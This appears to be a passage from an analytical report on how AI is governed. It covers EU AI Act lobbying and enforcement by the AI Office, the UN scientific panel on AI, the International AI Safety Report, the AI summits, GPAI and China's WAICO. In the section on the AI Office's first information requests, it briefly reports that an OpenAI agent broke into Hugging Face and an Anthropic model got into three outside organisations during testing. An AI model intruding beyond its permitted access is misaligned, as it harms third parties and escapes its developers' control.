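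Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, documents the contacts in more detail. Aleph Alpha met German ministers and state secretaries, including the chancellor, twelve times between June and November 2023, and its founder attended a cabinet retreat. In its lobbying papers, the company argued that the law should regulate only the applications of AI models, and this became the German government's position. Representatives of Mistral and Dust, another French company, had dinner with Macron. Dust's founder wrote afterwards that the week after he said something, he saw an announcement based on it from the top of the state.

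O had changed his own position too. As a minister in 2022, he said that Europe needed more regulation, even if that meant different rules from the United States. In 2023, as a lobbyist with shares in Mistral, he helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies warned that the Act would damage Europe's competitiveness. The change fits the view that people tend to argue for whoever employs them, though he may have been sincere, since ChatGPT had appeared in between and many people changed their minds about AI.

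This is fairly good evidence that the French and German governments were serving a national agenda. The change came late, it matched what domestic companies had asked for, and the governments said openly that they wanted European developers to succeed. The explanation fits Italy less well, because no Italian developer with a similar stake appears in these accounts.

It is less clear that the policy served French or German interests beyond those of the companies. In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which was to invest €15 million and run Mistral's models on its servers. MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* reports that Mistral was negotiating the deal while it lobbied for looser rules. Weaker rules would also have benefited large American developers, so the three governments may have helped them while trying to support their European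 rivals.

Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, was one of the paper's sharpest critics. He said that Parliament could not accept the proposal, and that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency and cybersecurity. Voss was free to oppose the ministries in Berlin because he answered to voters and his party rather than to them. His criticism suggests that the position came from the German government and its advisers, and that Germans in EU institutions did not generally share it.

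The three governments got only part of what they wanted. Corporate Europe Observatory calls the final Act a victory for the companies and says the December 2023 deal removed most of the binding duties that Parliament had proposed, including checks on fundamental rights. Mistral's director called the result "perfectly manageable". But the Act still includes the binding duties and two tiers that the three governments had opposed, and the fines they had wanted to postpone. All developers of general-purpose models must document them, and developers of models that pose "systemic risks" must also evaluate them and reduce the risks. The governments' preference for codes survives in a weaker form, since developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they meet their legal duties.

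The Commission's staff may have strongly influenced this outcome. Meyer reported that during the deadlock, the Commission produced a compromise text that dropped the term "foundation models" but required developers of powerful "general-purpose AI models" to document them and accept official monitoring. The final law is much closer to that text than to the three governments' paper. But Parliament was also pushing for such rules, so the Commission's drafting alone cannot explain the result.

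### The Board and the Office in practice

The AI Office must publish the Board's minutes but may redact them for confidentiality. The Board's rules require the minutes to summarize each discussion but not to record how each country voted. Even unredacted minutes might therefore not show whether, for example, France was more lenient than other members when a case involved Mistral.

The Board has had a more definite role in approving codes of practice. In one version of *Article 56* of the Act, the AI Office and the Board jointly assess whether a code for general-purpose models covers the legal duties. Another version, which probably reflects amendments made in July 2026, has the Commission alone make the assessment, though it must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion. National officials therefore seem to have gone from sharing in the decision to advising on it.

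The Commission also found a separate code on labelling AI-generated content adequate on 8 July 2026, and the Board did so the next day, according to the law firm Reed Smith. They may have agreed because the code was good, or because the AI Office had already settled the difficult points with national officials. In September 2025 the Office wrote to governments' EU ambassadors, asking them to nominate ministry officials to a sub-group on transparency (the AI Office's *Member States’ nominations AI Board sub-group on transparency*, 2025), so governments could have raised objections early.

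A larger change came the same month, when the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, many of which national authorities would have enforced. Most of these rules will now apply from December 2027, and those for systems built into regulated products from August 2028. The Commission itself had proposed the amendments in November 2025, so national officials did not overrule more cautious Commission staff to get the delay.

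The amendments also increased the AI Office's powers. Marcelin notes that the Commission's proposal would have the Office supervise AI systems built into very large online platforms and systems whose developer also made the underlying model. By October 2026 the Office had both tasks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Governments accepted this loss of control. Most have no large AI developer to protect, so they probably had little to lose. The Commission gained from its own proposal, which is a reason not to treat it as a disinterested adviser on who should enforce the law.

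The duties on general-purpose models were not delayed. They had applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026 (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on 29 August according to Mondaq. Mätzler, whose company represents model developers before the Office, found its approach noticeably stricter than the cooperative one it had taken before August.

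Mondaq describes two sets of requests. The first covered security, outside evaluations and how developers monitor the use of their models. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

Some of the security requests came after an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model got into three outside organisations over the summer. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the Office wrote to both companies after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. It may not, because the Act regulates models placed on the EU market and the break-ins happened during the companies' own testing.

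According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is also building secure facilities to test advanced models itself, and a spokesman said it was high time for developers to get their models under control. None of the steps reported so far needed the Board's agreement. An evaluation would be the first step to require the Board's advice.

### How neutral the AI Office is

The AI Office is much more independent of any single government than the Board is. EU staff rules bar its permanent officials from taking instructions from outside their institution, and no government can recall them. The Commission also uses seconded national experts, and one from the French government would be in an awkward position in a case against Mistral, a French company. The Office could avoid most of this problem by not assigning these experts to cases involving companies from their own country.

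The AI Office can be independent of national governments and still be subject to political influence. The Act defines the Office as a function of the Commission, so it is not a separate agency. Its enforcement powers formally belong to the Commission, whose members are politicians. Each national government nominates one commissioner, who must not take instructions once in office. The Commission also chooses the scientific panel and can decline to act on its alerts. If commissioners dropped a case for political reasons, the Office's staff could not pursue it alone.

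Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner who has spoken publicly for the Office's enforcement work, is also responsible for "technological sovereignty", which includes reducing Europe's dependence on foreign technology. She therefore has an interest both in controlling American models and in helping European ones, though this need not distort enforcement. The Office may be neutral between France and Poland while favouring Europe over the United States. Most of the developers it supervises most closely are American, so strict enforcement would do Europe relatively little harm. The Office's treatment of Mistral would be a better test of its neutrality, but the Commission has not published a list of the companies that received its first requests, so its treatment of Mistral and of American developers cannot yet be compared.

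Companies have good access to the Commission as well as to governments. By Corporate Europe Observatory's count, 78 per cent of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with corporate interests. A later report by the same group and LobbyControl found that large technology companies had "structural advantages" in the drafting of the code of practice for general-purpose models, according to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants*. SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance* puts the combined spending of Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft on influencing EU technology rules at more than €35 million in 2025. All three organisations campaign against corporate influence, and meetings and spending measure access better than results. The Office also has ordinary reasons to talk to developers, who know their models best. Still, a permanent staff independent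 of governments can become too close to the companies it regulates.

The effect of American pressure on the Office is harder to predict. Help Net Security notes that enforcement could worsen already tense relations between the Commission and the large American companies. But the Commission fined Google a total of €890 million in July 2026 under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, according to etailment. In January, it had also opened an investigation into X over sexualised images made with the company's Grok tool. These cases suggest that the Commission will act against American companies at least sometimes.

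Access to frontier models may be harder to secure. If the White House asked companies to withhold new models from Brussels, as it reportedly did with Britain, a company selling the model in the EU would face a fine for refusing access. But the company could keep the model off the European market, and the US government could again restrict exports. The Commission's legal powers give it more leverage than Britain has, though they are weakest when a developer is willing to give up European customers.

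By early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have fined any developer of a general-purpose model or required any to change or withdraw a model. A request for information causes a company some work and a little embarrassment, so it is weak evidence of how the Office would behave when much more money was at stake. It is also too early to know whether commissioners will accept their staff's advice in a difficult case, or whether governments will use the Board's right of consultation to slow such a case down. The first evaluation of a European developer's model would be especially informative, because at least one government would have a strong reason to object.

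## Scientific panels on AI and the climate panel they are compared with

The experts on the AI Act's scientific panel can send an alert without any government's consent, but they serve one regulator in one market. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the International AI Safety Report assess AI for governments around the world. Commentators often compare them with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which was set up in 1988 and summarises climate research for governments. The three differ most in what a government can do about a finding it dislikes.

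| | UN panel on AI | International AI Safety Report | Climate panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the experts | The UN Secretary-General proposes them and the General Assembly appoints them | The chair | A bureau that governments elect, working from nominations |
| Who settles the wording | The 40 members | The chair | Authors and governments together, in the summary |
| What an objecting government can do | Nothing formal | Have its nominee's view noted in a footnote or appendix | Hold up the sentence |
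| Who provides the staff | UN agencies, led by the UN's digital office | The UK's AI Security Institute | A secretariat at the World Meteorological Organization |

### How the UN panel got its members

The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025, along with the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum where all UN members can discuss the panel's findings. The resolution passed by consensus. At the same meeting, the United States asked for a vote on an unrelated text and cast the only vote against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The United States was therefore willing to break consensus that day, but did not do so on the AI resolution.

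An open call that autumn drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the United Nations. Secretary-General António Guterres proposed 40 people to serve in a personal capacity for three years. He had to balance expertise, discipline, region and gender, and to give "due consideration" to governments' nominations. No country could have more than two members, and only the United States, China and Germany have two.

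In February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the list. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The American representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted for the list, as did Russia and China, according to the Inquirer.

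The United States objected to the panel itself, even though the list included two Americans. Washington evidently did not see them as its delegates, or did not think having two was worth much.

Ukraine supported the panel, but its representative had "serious reservations" about the expert Russia had nominated, who he said had close links with Russian institutions and a management role at a leading state-owned bank. The concern is reasonable, even though Ukraine is at war with Russia and would probably have disliked any Russian nominee. Members promise not to take instructions from any government, but someone who works for a state-owned employer may know what the state wants without being told. Governments voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not reject one candidate without voting against the other 39.

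### What governments wanted from the panel

Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes the bargaining over the panel in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. He says the developing countries wanted a loose link through which governments could guide the panel's administration and governance, and a larger role in nominating its members. The richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Oweke was a party to the dispute, but his account fits what the two sides said in public. When the General Assembly created the panel, the European Union's speaker stressed its scientific independence, while the developing countries' speaker stressed their inclusion and said the group's "considerable flexibility" did not mean it had given up its priorities.

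The richer countries' position is better for scientific independence, but it also suited them. Independent experts, wherever they come from, will rely heavily on research from the few countries that lead in AI. The panel later acknowledged that evidence on AI's effects comes mainly from high-income, English-language settings. A government with no AI laboratory of its own may need a say over the panel's questions to get its concerns discussed at all. After the February vote, China urged the panel to treat capacity-building, meaning help for countries to develop and use AI themselves, as a "core issue". That would help many poor countries and also fits China's efforts to lead them.

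Governments did agree that large technology companies should not influence the panel. They had limited success in preventing this, since by Oweke's count four of the 40 members work mainly for big American technology firms.

Governments also agreed to limit UN staff to administrative and logistical support, because UN agencies have interests of their own. Oweke writes that the agencies compete for mandates and shrinking donations, and that some lobby governments to strengthen their own role at another agency's expense or give self-serving advice about the rules. Governments were also unwilling to give the work to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies alone, and wanted to involve a wider group of agencies.

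The result only partly matches what they had in mind. The head of that office, Amandeep Gill, coordinates the secretariat, which also includes people from the UN's telecommunications and cultural agencies. The United Nations says staff may give "substantive support" when the panel asks for it, but do not direct its scientific work. Three editors from the United Nations University helped draft the first report. They answered to the panel on its content and to the university only on administrative matters. Another nine people from UN agencies served as rapporteurs, and the published rule on who answers to whom does not mention them.

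In this case, governments with opposed views all thought that an independent secretariat would bring its own agenda, though it is supposed to protect a body from national ones.

### A chair who can overrule governments' nominees

The International AI Safety Report originated at the AI summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in 2023. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, to lead the report. The UK government said that similar efforts, such as the climate panel, had inspired the report's guiding principles, but the government did not adopt the climate panel's rule that governments approve the summary.

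The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the procedure for the first report. The chair decides its scope, chooses the writers and makes the final decisions on the text. Governments nominate people to an Expert Advisory Panel, which meets at least twice during the work and comments on drafts.

Suppose a draft says that users can easily strip the safeguards from models that anyone may download. If a government that promotes such models disagrees, its nominee can object at a meeting. The chair and the secretariat must then look for wording that everyone accepts, and if they cannot find it, the chair decides. The nominee sees a near-final version and can have a differing view noted in a footnote or an appendix, but the sentence stays in.

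That procedure was due for revision before later editions, but the division of powers seems to have lasted. Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the independent experts had full discretion over the content. More than 100 experts contributed. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated an adviser.

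These nominations are the only formal backing governments gave the 2026 edition, and they fall well short of endorsement, since a government can send an adviser and later ignore the report. The figure of 29 is not proof of American support either, because it does not show whether the United States was still taking part in 2026. In July 2025 the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* listed nominees from 28 of the 30 invited countries, with Australia and the Philippines still to choose. The American nominee at the time was a lawyer in the US Commerce Department.

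About half of the national nominees on the 2025 list worked for ministries or government agencies. China nominated a professor at its Academy of Sciences, and Japan nominated the chief technology officer of Sony. The nominees' employers matter less than they would on a council because nominees can only advise, and the report's independence depends mostly on the chair.

The report also depends to some extent on Britain. The UK government (2025) agreed to provide the secretariat until the participating countries found it a long-term international home, and placed it in the body now called the AI Security Institute. Under the 2024 procedure, the secretariat advises the chair on whom to recruit, collects the nominees' comments and coordinates the edits that follow. The chair can overrule the secretariat but, with a hundred contributors, has to rely on it heavily. Britain has an interest in being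 seen as a leader in AI safety, and hosting the report helps with that. Nothing published so far shows that this interest has affected the findings.

The report and the UN panel overlap. Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. Balaraman Ravindran, India's nominee to the report, is a member of the panel. Gill, who coordinates the panel's secretariat, was the UN's nominee on the report's 2025 list. The panel also cites the report repeatedly, so when the two agree, for example that tests of AI models are lagging behind what the models can do, their agreement does not amount to two independent opinions.

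### Line-by-line approval in the climate panel

Governments help to define the climate panel's questions, review its drafts and approve its summaries, while the experts assess the evidence and write the reports, as the Council on Foreign Relations article explains. Once a report is drafted, government delegates meet the authors for several days and go through the Summary for Policymakers line by line. The delegates must reach consensus on every line, and the authors make sure that the wording still agrees with their chapters. Governments accept the much longer full report as a whole, without line-by-line editing, so what they cut from the summary usually survives in the chapters.

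One example comes from Berlin in April 2014, when governments approved the climate panel's summary on mitigation, or limiting climate change. The draft included figures that grouped countries' emissions by national income and showed how much of the recent growth came from middle-income countries. Several developing countries objected, and the figures were left out of the summary but stayed in the underlying report.

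The passage on international cooperation also shrank. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who co-led the chapter behind it, protested later that month in an open letter, *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* By his account, governments removed almost three quarters of the text, including nearly all the explanations and examples, and one or two countries could sometimes get a sentence removed. Many of the delegates also represented their countries in the UN climate negotiations, which Stavins considered a conflict of interest because they were approving an assessment of agreements they negotiated. The IPCC still published the full chapter.

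Stavins was defending text he had helped write. But he did not accuse the delegates of bad faith, since he thought they were doing their jobs, and his description fits well with delegates acting on their governments' instructions. The Berlin meeting also allows a fairly direct comparison between its decision and the draft the delegates were given. The cuts to the passage on cooperation protected governments' negotiating positions, so ordinary scientific disagreement is an unlikely explanation.

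The developing countries had a stronger argument about the figures than this suggests. Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha, who had worked on the same report, argued in *Science* that the way such data are presented has political implications. Grouping countries by income draws attention to the fast growth of emissions in China and other middle-income countries, while showing past emissions or emissions per person would draw it to Europe and the United States. A new climate treaty was due the following year, and a government could reasonably worry that the figures would be used to decide which countries had to cut emissions.

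The consensus rule makes such losses likely even when most governments are reasonable. Suppose there are 100 governments and each has a 1 per cent chance of rejecting a particular sentence. If they decide independently, the chance that none rejects it is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. Under majority voting, the sentence would almost certainly pass. Real delegates try to reword a sentence before they delete it, and they often object in groups, so the true losses are probably smaller. But a sentence that embarrasses one government is much less likely to survive, because that government is very likely to object.

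### What the UN panel published without approval

The UN panel's first report appeared on 1 July 2026, less than five months after its members were appointed. Ressa said at the launch that the members had written it in about a month and a half. They divided into seven working groups, met as a whole every week, and left urgent editing to a small group whose meetings any member could join. Neither the UN nor any government approved the text.

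The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) contains several findings that would have met resistance at a meeting like the one in Berlin. The panel put 75 per cent of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI computing clusters in the United States and 15 per cent in China. It warned that such concentration could enable "authoritarian capture" and weaken democratic accountability. It described AI surveillance that allows governments and businesses to monitor whole populations. It also cited a study of 37 countries in which language models gave more favourable ratings to countries with tighter control of the media. It wrote that wider access to computing power would reduce the "coercive power" of withdrawing it. The United States might have objected to that finding because it is the largest supplier.

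The members were more careful about naming governments. They named the United States and China when they gave market shares, but named no country in the passages on surveillance and media control. In a box on elections, they described fake recordings of "a sitting Head of State" that urged people not to vote in a primary, without naming the country. Romania, whose constitutional court annulled an election, appears only in a footnote. The panel may have wanted to keep attention on the technology. It may also have found that 40 people from 37 countries could agree more easily on a finding that named no country, in which case the experts were showing some of the caution of government negotiators.

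Ressa told the General Assembly in June that members had built "toward the center" to reach agreement, and that governments would be getting "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary* (2026). But she also said that differences between nations had not been the hardest part, and that scientists from every region had looked at the evidence and reached the same conclusions on most issues. If so, the panel's experience was very different from Berlin, where a lot of the trouble was between countries. However, Ressa was presenting her own panel's work as co-chair, and the members' discussions are not public.

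Before the panel started, governments had also used the resolution to limit it to non-military matters. The report therefore leaves out autonomous weapons and the military side of chemical and biological misuse.

Governments also set the rule that the panel makes no policy recommendations. At the launch, a journalist asked why it had not proposed an international body to examine new models before their release. The United States had lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 the night before. Bengio replied that recommendations would make the panel's work "very politicized" and damage its ability to provide evidence, according to a United Nations transcript. Ressa said that leaving them out made the report usable in both Washington and Beijing.

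Some passages still come close to recommendations, and a few of these favour the UN. The panel called a UN-based platform "one promising option" for regular talks between AI developers, governments and scientists. It also wrote that a global AI fund proposed by the Secretary-General might help pay for computing power and talent. Many independent experts would agree with both ideas. But governments had tried to keep UN staff out of the panel's substantive work because they expected staff to promote the UN's role. The panel has not published the drafts that would show where these passages came from.

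### Funders, interests and missing rules

A week after the launch, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) argued that the panel was asking for trust it had not yet earned. The panel's funders are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the private Omidyar Network Fund. The panel's report names them but gives no amounts or conditions. Tucker and colleagues said that this is not evidence of capture, but they pointed out that a panel worried about the concentration of AI in a few rich countries is paid for by three rich governments and a fund whose money comes from the technology industry.

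The panel depends on donors. When Bengio briefed the General Assembly, he asked governments to keep paying for meetings like the one the panel had held in Madrid. Spain, one of the donors, had offered to host the first in-person meeting and had helped steer the founding resolution through the Assembly. Nothing in the report looks like a favour to Spain. But even without a formal veto, a donor unhappy with the panel could put pressure on it by threatening to stop paying. Tucker and colleagues want governments to pay into a common pool, which would make such a threat harder to carry out.

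The United Nations says panel members must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could cause a conflict, but the report does not include their declarations. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, while the climate panel keeps its declarations confidential and has a committee review them. Publication would be especially useful for the UN panel because its members include employees of companies whose products it assesses, and because Ukraine's complaint was about this kind of interest.

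The panel has also not explained how it settles disagreements. According to Oweke, governments could not agree on detailed working rules, so they adopted a vague resolution. A meeting of all member governments decides the climate panel's rules. In February, the British representative asked the AI panel's new members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and to publish the result. The preliminary report describes its findings as a "broad consensus" that no member has to endorse in full. It does not specify how many members had to agree or record who dissented on what.

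Tucker and colleagues think the panel gave frontier AI and catastrophic risk too much space compared with the harm that existing systems already do, and they note that this emphasis matches the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members. Ressa's comment about the floor and the ceiling implies that some members wanted stronger warnings. Both could be true, since a small group may have chosen the topics while the whole panel softened the wording. The dispute can't be settled without a record of how the panel chose its priorities and what its members disagreed about.

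Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so she is hardly an opponent of the idea. One of the article's complaints, that it is unclear whether governments filter the panel's text, seems too strong. The panel states that it had full discretion over the content, and the United Nations says that the findings need no UN approval. A government may still have put informal pressure on a member, but governments have no line-by-line review in which to cut text.

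### What approval might have bought

The case for letting governments approve a summary is that they may then find it harder to reject. A delegate who has spent a week arguing over a sentence and then accepted it cannot easily say later that it came from foreign scientists with an agenda. Oweke makes the related argument that governments give political legitimacy to bodies they see as responsive to them, and that findings produced in complete isolation may end up irrelevant to policy.

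The climate panel's record gives this argument only moderate support. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of its report on global warming of 1.5°C, which the Paris climate conference had requested. At the UN climate talks two months later, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report, although all four belong to the panel that had approved it by consensus. Approval committed them to little, but it made their position harder to defend, since they were disputing how to receive the report and not the wording they had let through. The approval process has also become more difficult as climate change has become more politicised.

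Government approval would probably work worse for AI at present. The United States has most of the computing power and voted against the UN panel's membership. If the panel had needed consensus among governments, American delegates could have blocked the passages on concentration, or the whole summary. The panel would have lost some of its most useful findings without gaining any commitment from the country they mainly concern. Approval might do more to win over developing countries, which asked for a closer link and did not get it, but few of them have frontier developers to regulate.

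Time is another problem, because the UN panel has to report every year, while the climate panel takes six or seven years to complete a cycle of assessments. The figures in the UN panel's preliminary report ran only to May 2026, and Ressa said at the July launch that May already felt like a while ago. A long approval meeting would make the figures even older by publication, though a short summary could perhaps be approved in a few days.

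The International AI Safety Report's footnotes look like a better compromise for now. A government has to put its objection in writing, so readers can judge its reasons, and it cannot remove the finding. The UN panel could go a little further and publish governments' comments on a draft with its replies. This would not bind anyone to the findings, but it would give developing countries a way to be heard and record which governments objected to what.

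Governments already have some influence over what the panel does next. Its members plan to take account of the Global Dialogue's outcomes and say they are ready to take on new tasks from member states. They have listed child safety, the environment and the effectiveness of AI rules among the possible subjects of shorter briefs before a full report in 2027. The members' terms end in February 2029, and governments that want a more agreeable panel after that may find it easier to appoint different people than to dispute the wording of its reports.

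## The AI summits, the Global Partnership on AI and the World AI Cooperation Organization

A government may gain some influence over an expert panel by paying for it, but running a summit gives it many more opportunities, because its officials choose the guests, set the agenda and write the first draft of the final text. The AI summits have no permanent secretariat, so each host's officials do this work and then hand over to another country's. The Global Partnership on AI had a permanent staff, and the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July 2026, is due to have one.

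### From safety to the host's priorities

Britain called the first meeting, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the AI Safety Summit. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration there, warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. South Korea and Britain ran the second summit in May 2024, dropped "Safety" from the title and gave innovation and inclusion as much weight as safety. France called its meeting in February 2025 the AI Action Summit, with separate tracks on subjects such as culture and the future of work. India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi a year later and focused on access to AI and its use in development.

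Each choice suited the host. Britain wanted to lead on AI safety, and France used its summit to announce €109 billion of AI investment in France. India was the first developing country to host, and it had good reason to care more about access to computing power than about the risks of models American companies were building.

The final texts changed as well. France could decide what the Paris statement said, and the statement was mostly about access, jobs and the environment, though it praised the earlier summits' work on safety and noted the voluntary commitments made there. About 60 countries signed it, but Britain and the United States, which has most of the leading AI developers, refused. The British government said the text was not clear enough about global governance in practice and did too little on national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit he had come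 to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety.

Many governments seem to have wanted the change, so the hosts may not fully explain it. The UN collected more than 1,500 written submissions before its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, and that most other groups put safety first. A neutral secretariat that listened to its members might therefore have moved the summits in much the same direction, though probably with less emphasis on French investment.

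### The promises made in Seoul

Two promises made at the Seoul summit were due by the Paris summit. Sixteen companies said they would publish frameworks for managing severe risks from their models. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs in the days around the Paris meeting, but some others missed the deadline. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU also promised to develop proposals on risk thresholds, meaning levels of risk too severe to accept without further precautions, but the Paris statement contains no thresholds.

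The companies' promise probably did better because each company had to produce its own document, and anyone could see whether it had. The ministers had made a joint promise, so no particular government had failed when nothing appeared. France had other plans for its summit, and the summits had no permanent staff to put the thresholds back on the agenda. Even a determined secretariat might not have got an agreement, because the Trump administration had taken office three weeks earlier and was hostile to new rules.

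### Three ways to run the summits

Shortly before the Paris meeting, *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) compared ways to make the summits less improvised. The memo was sympathetic to the summits. Henry de Zoete, who now directs Britain's AI Security Institute, was one of its main authors, and organisers of earlier summits took part in a workshop for it. Velasco and colleagues thought the series had done well without a formal structure, but that it relied heavily on hosts who could organise a complex event quickly. The first hosts also knew a lot about advanced AI, and later ones might not.

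The memo offers three kinds of secretariat. Their likely benefits and costs are roughly these:

| Option | Who prepares the summit | Likely benefit | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light coordination | The host, with a small working group | Cheap and quick to set up | Knowledge is lost at each handover |
| Hybrid | A small core team that stays, plus the host's own staff | Some memory of past promises | The host can still override the team |
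| Formal secretariat | Staff independent of the host, housed in an international organisation | Most continuity | Members must agree on money and a mandate, and the staff may become slow and bureaucratic |

Velasco and colleagues recommended the hybrid. Past, current and next hosts would work together as a "troika", and officials would meet between summits to check progress on earlier commitments. Countries with advanced AI would set the agenda for one summit track, on governing the most capable systems, and the host would set it for the other, on wider public benefits.

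Under this plan, South Korea, France and India would have prepared the Paris summit together. France could have put culture and jobs in the second track, and the risk thresholds would probably have stayed in the first. The core team could have asked each government for its proposals in the autumn. But the memo leaves hosts with "final authority over their summit's deliverables". France could therefore still have left the thresholds out of the final text, and the plan would mainly have made the omission easier to notice.

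A drawback of the two tracks is that most countries would have no say in the first, although they would share the risks, while the leading AI companies would take part as members or observers. A government without a frontier developer could fairly complain that the companies had a larger role than it did.

A formal secretariat would take more power away from the summit's host. The international organisation that employed the staff would become the new and more permanent host of the series. The Global Partnership on AI worked partly this way.

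### The Global Partnership on AI

France and Canada first proposed the Global Partnership on AI in 2018. It began work in June 2020 with 15 founding members, which committed themselves to AI that respects human rights and their shared democratic values. National agendas played a part from the beginning. The United States had been reluctant to join, and when it did, its chief technology officer, Michael Kratsios, presented the partnership partly as an answer to China's use of AI.

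A council of ministers set the overall direction of the Global Partnership on AI. A steering committee of government representatives and experts decided the plans of the working groups, which covered responsible AI, data governance, the future of work and the commercial use of AI. The OECD provided the secretariat in Paris. Two centres provided much of the practical support, one in Montreal funded by Canada and Quebec and one in Paris funded by France.

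If the Global Partnership on AI's experts on work wanted to study how employers use AI to choose between job applicants, they would propose a project. The steering committee would accept it into the yearly plan, and the Paris centre would help them carry it out. They would then publish a report with a notice that it gave their personal opinions, not the views of the partnership's members. Ministers adopted general declarations at their annual meetings but did not have to respond to the experts' recommendations.

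This gap between the reports and any decision is probably the main reason critics found the partnership had little influence. The partnership was reasonably well organised. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) scored 15 AI governance bodies and agreements from 0 to 5 on how much formal structure each had, such as a founding charter, permanent staff and a way of voting. The partnership scored 4, one more than the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue. A permanent staff could keep its projects going from year to year but had no power to make ministries read the results.

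The two centres also gave Canada and France some power over the experts' work. A working group could choose its subject, but it needed researchers, project managers and money to do much work on it, and the host governments supplied most of these. The governments could influence the programme by funding some projects more readily than others.

In July 2024 the partnership combined its work with the OECD's and kept its own name. Its 44 members are the 38 OECD countries and six others that take part on equal terms. Its experts now depend less on the two centres and work more closely with OECD staff, who regularly deal with the ministries that write AI policy. This probably gives the experts' reports a better chance of reaching someone who can use them. The merger did not give the partnership power over any developer, and it did little for governments that felt left out, because the OECD's members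 are still mostly rich countries.

### What is known about China's organisation

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization, or WAICO, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement there on 16 July 2026. The signatories included Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia, according to Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026). The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* also lists Belarus, Serbia and Cuba. Another eight countries, including Vietnam, Iran, Tanzania and Georgia, signed at the end of the month, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

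By November there were 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify the agreement. *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese newspaper Economic Daily (经济日报), described the organisation as still being set up. Russia accepted the agreement the same month. *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, published on the Russian business site Klerk (Клерк.ру), gives 26 November as the date the agreement takes effect, but that may apply only to Russia.

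The agreement creates a Council to make decisions and a Secretariat to carry them out, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. The Russian foreign ministry has published the text. Press accounts of it cover the organisation's aims and structure but do not explain how the Council votes, who pays or how the Secretariat recruits its staff. In June, a month before the signing, Guey and colleagues wrote that it was still undefined who would pay and who would decide.

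The agreement calls WAICO an "independent" intergovernmental organisation, meaning that it is legally outside the UN system, although Klerk reports that it is to use the UN as its central platform. The word does not mean that WAICO's staff are independent of the Chinese government, which would depend on the rules for their instructions, pay and careers.

The rules on staffing and funding could matter more than the votes. If each of the 38 members had one vote, China would have less than 3 per cent of the total. But if half the staff were Chinese officials on secondment and China paid most of the budget, Chinese officials would draft many of the papers the Council voted on, and other members would know that a serious quarrel with China might leave the organisation without money. China would have much less control with the same voting rule if the organisation recruited its own staff from many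 countries and no member paid more than a fifth of the costs.

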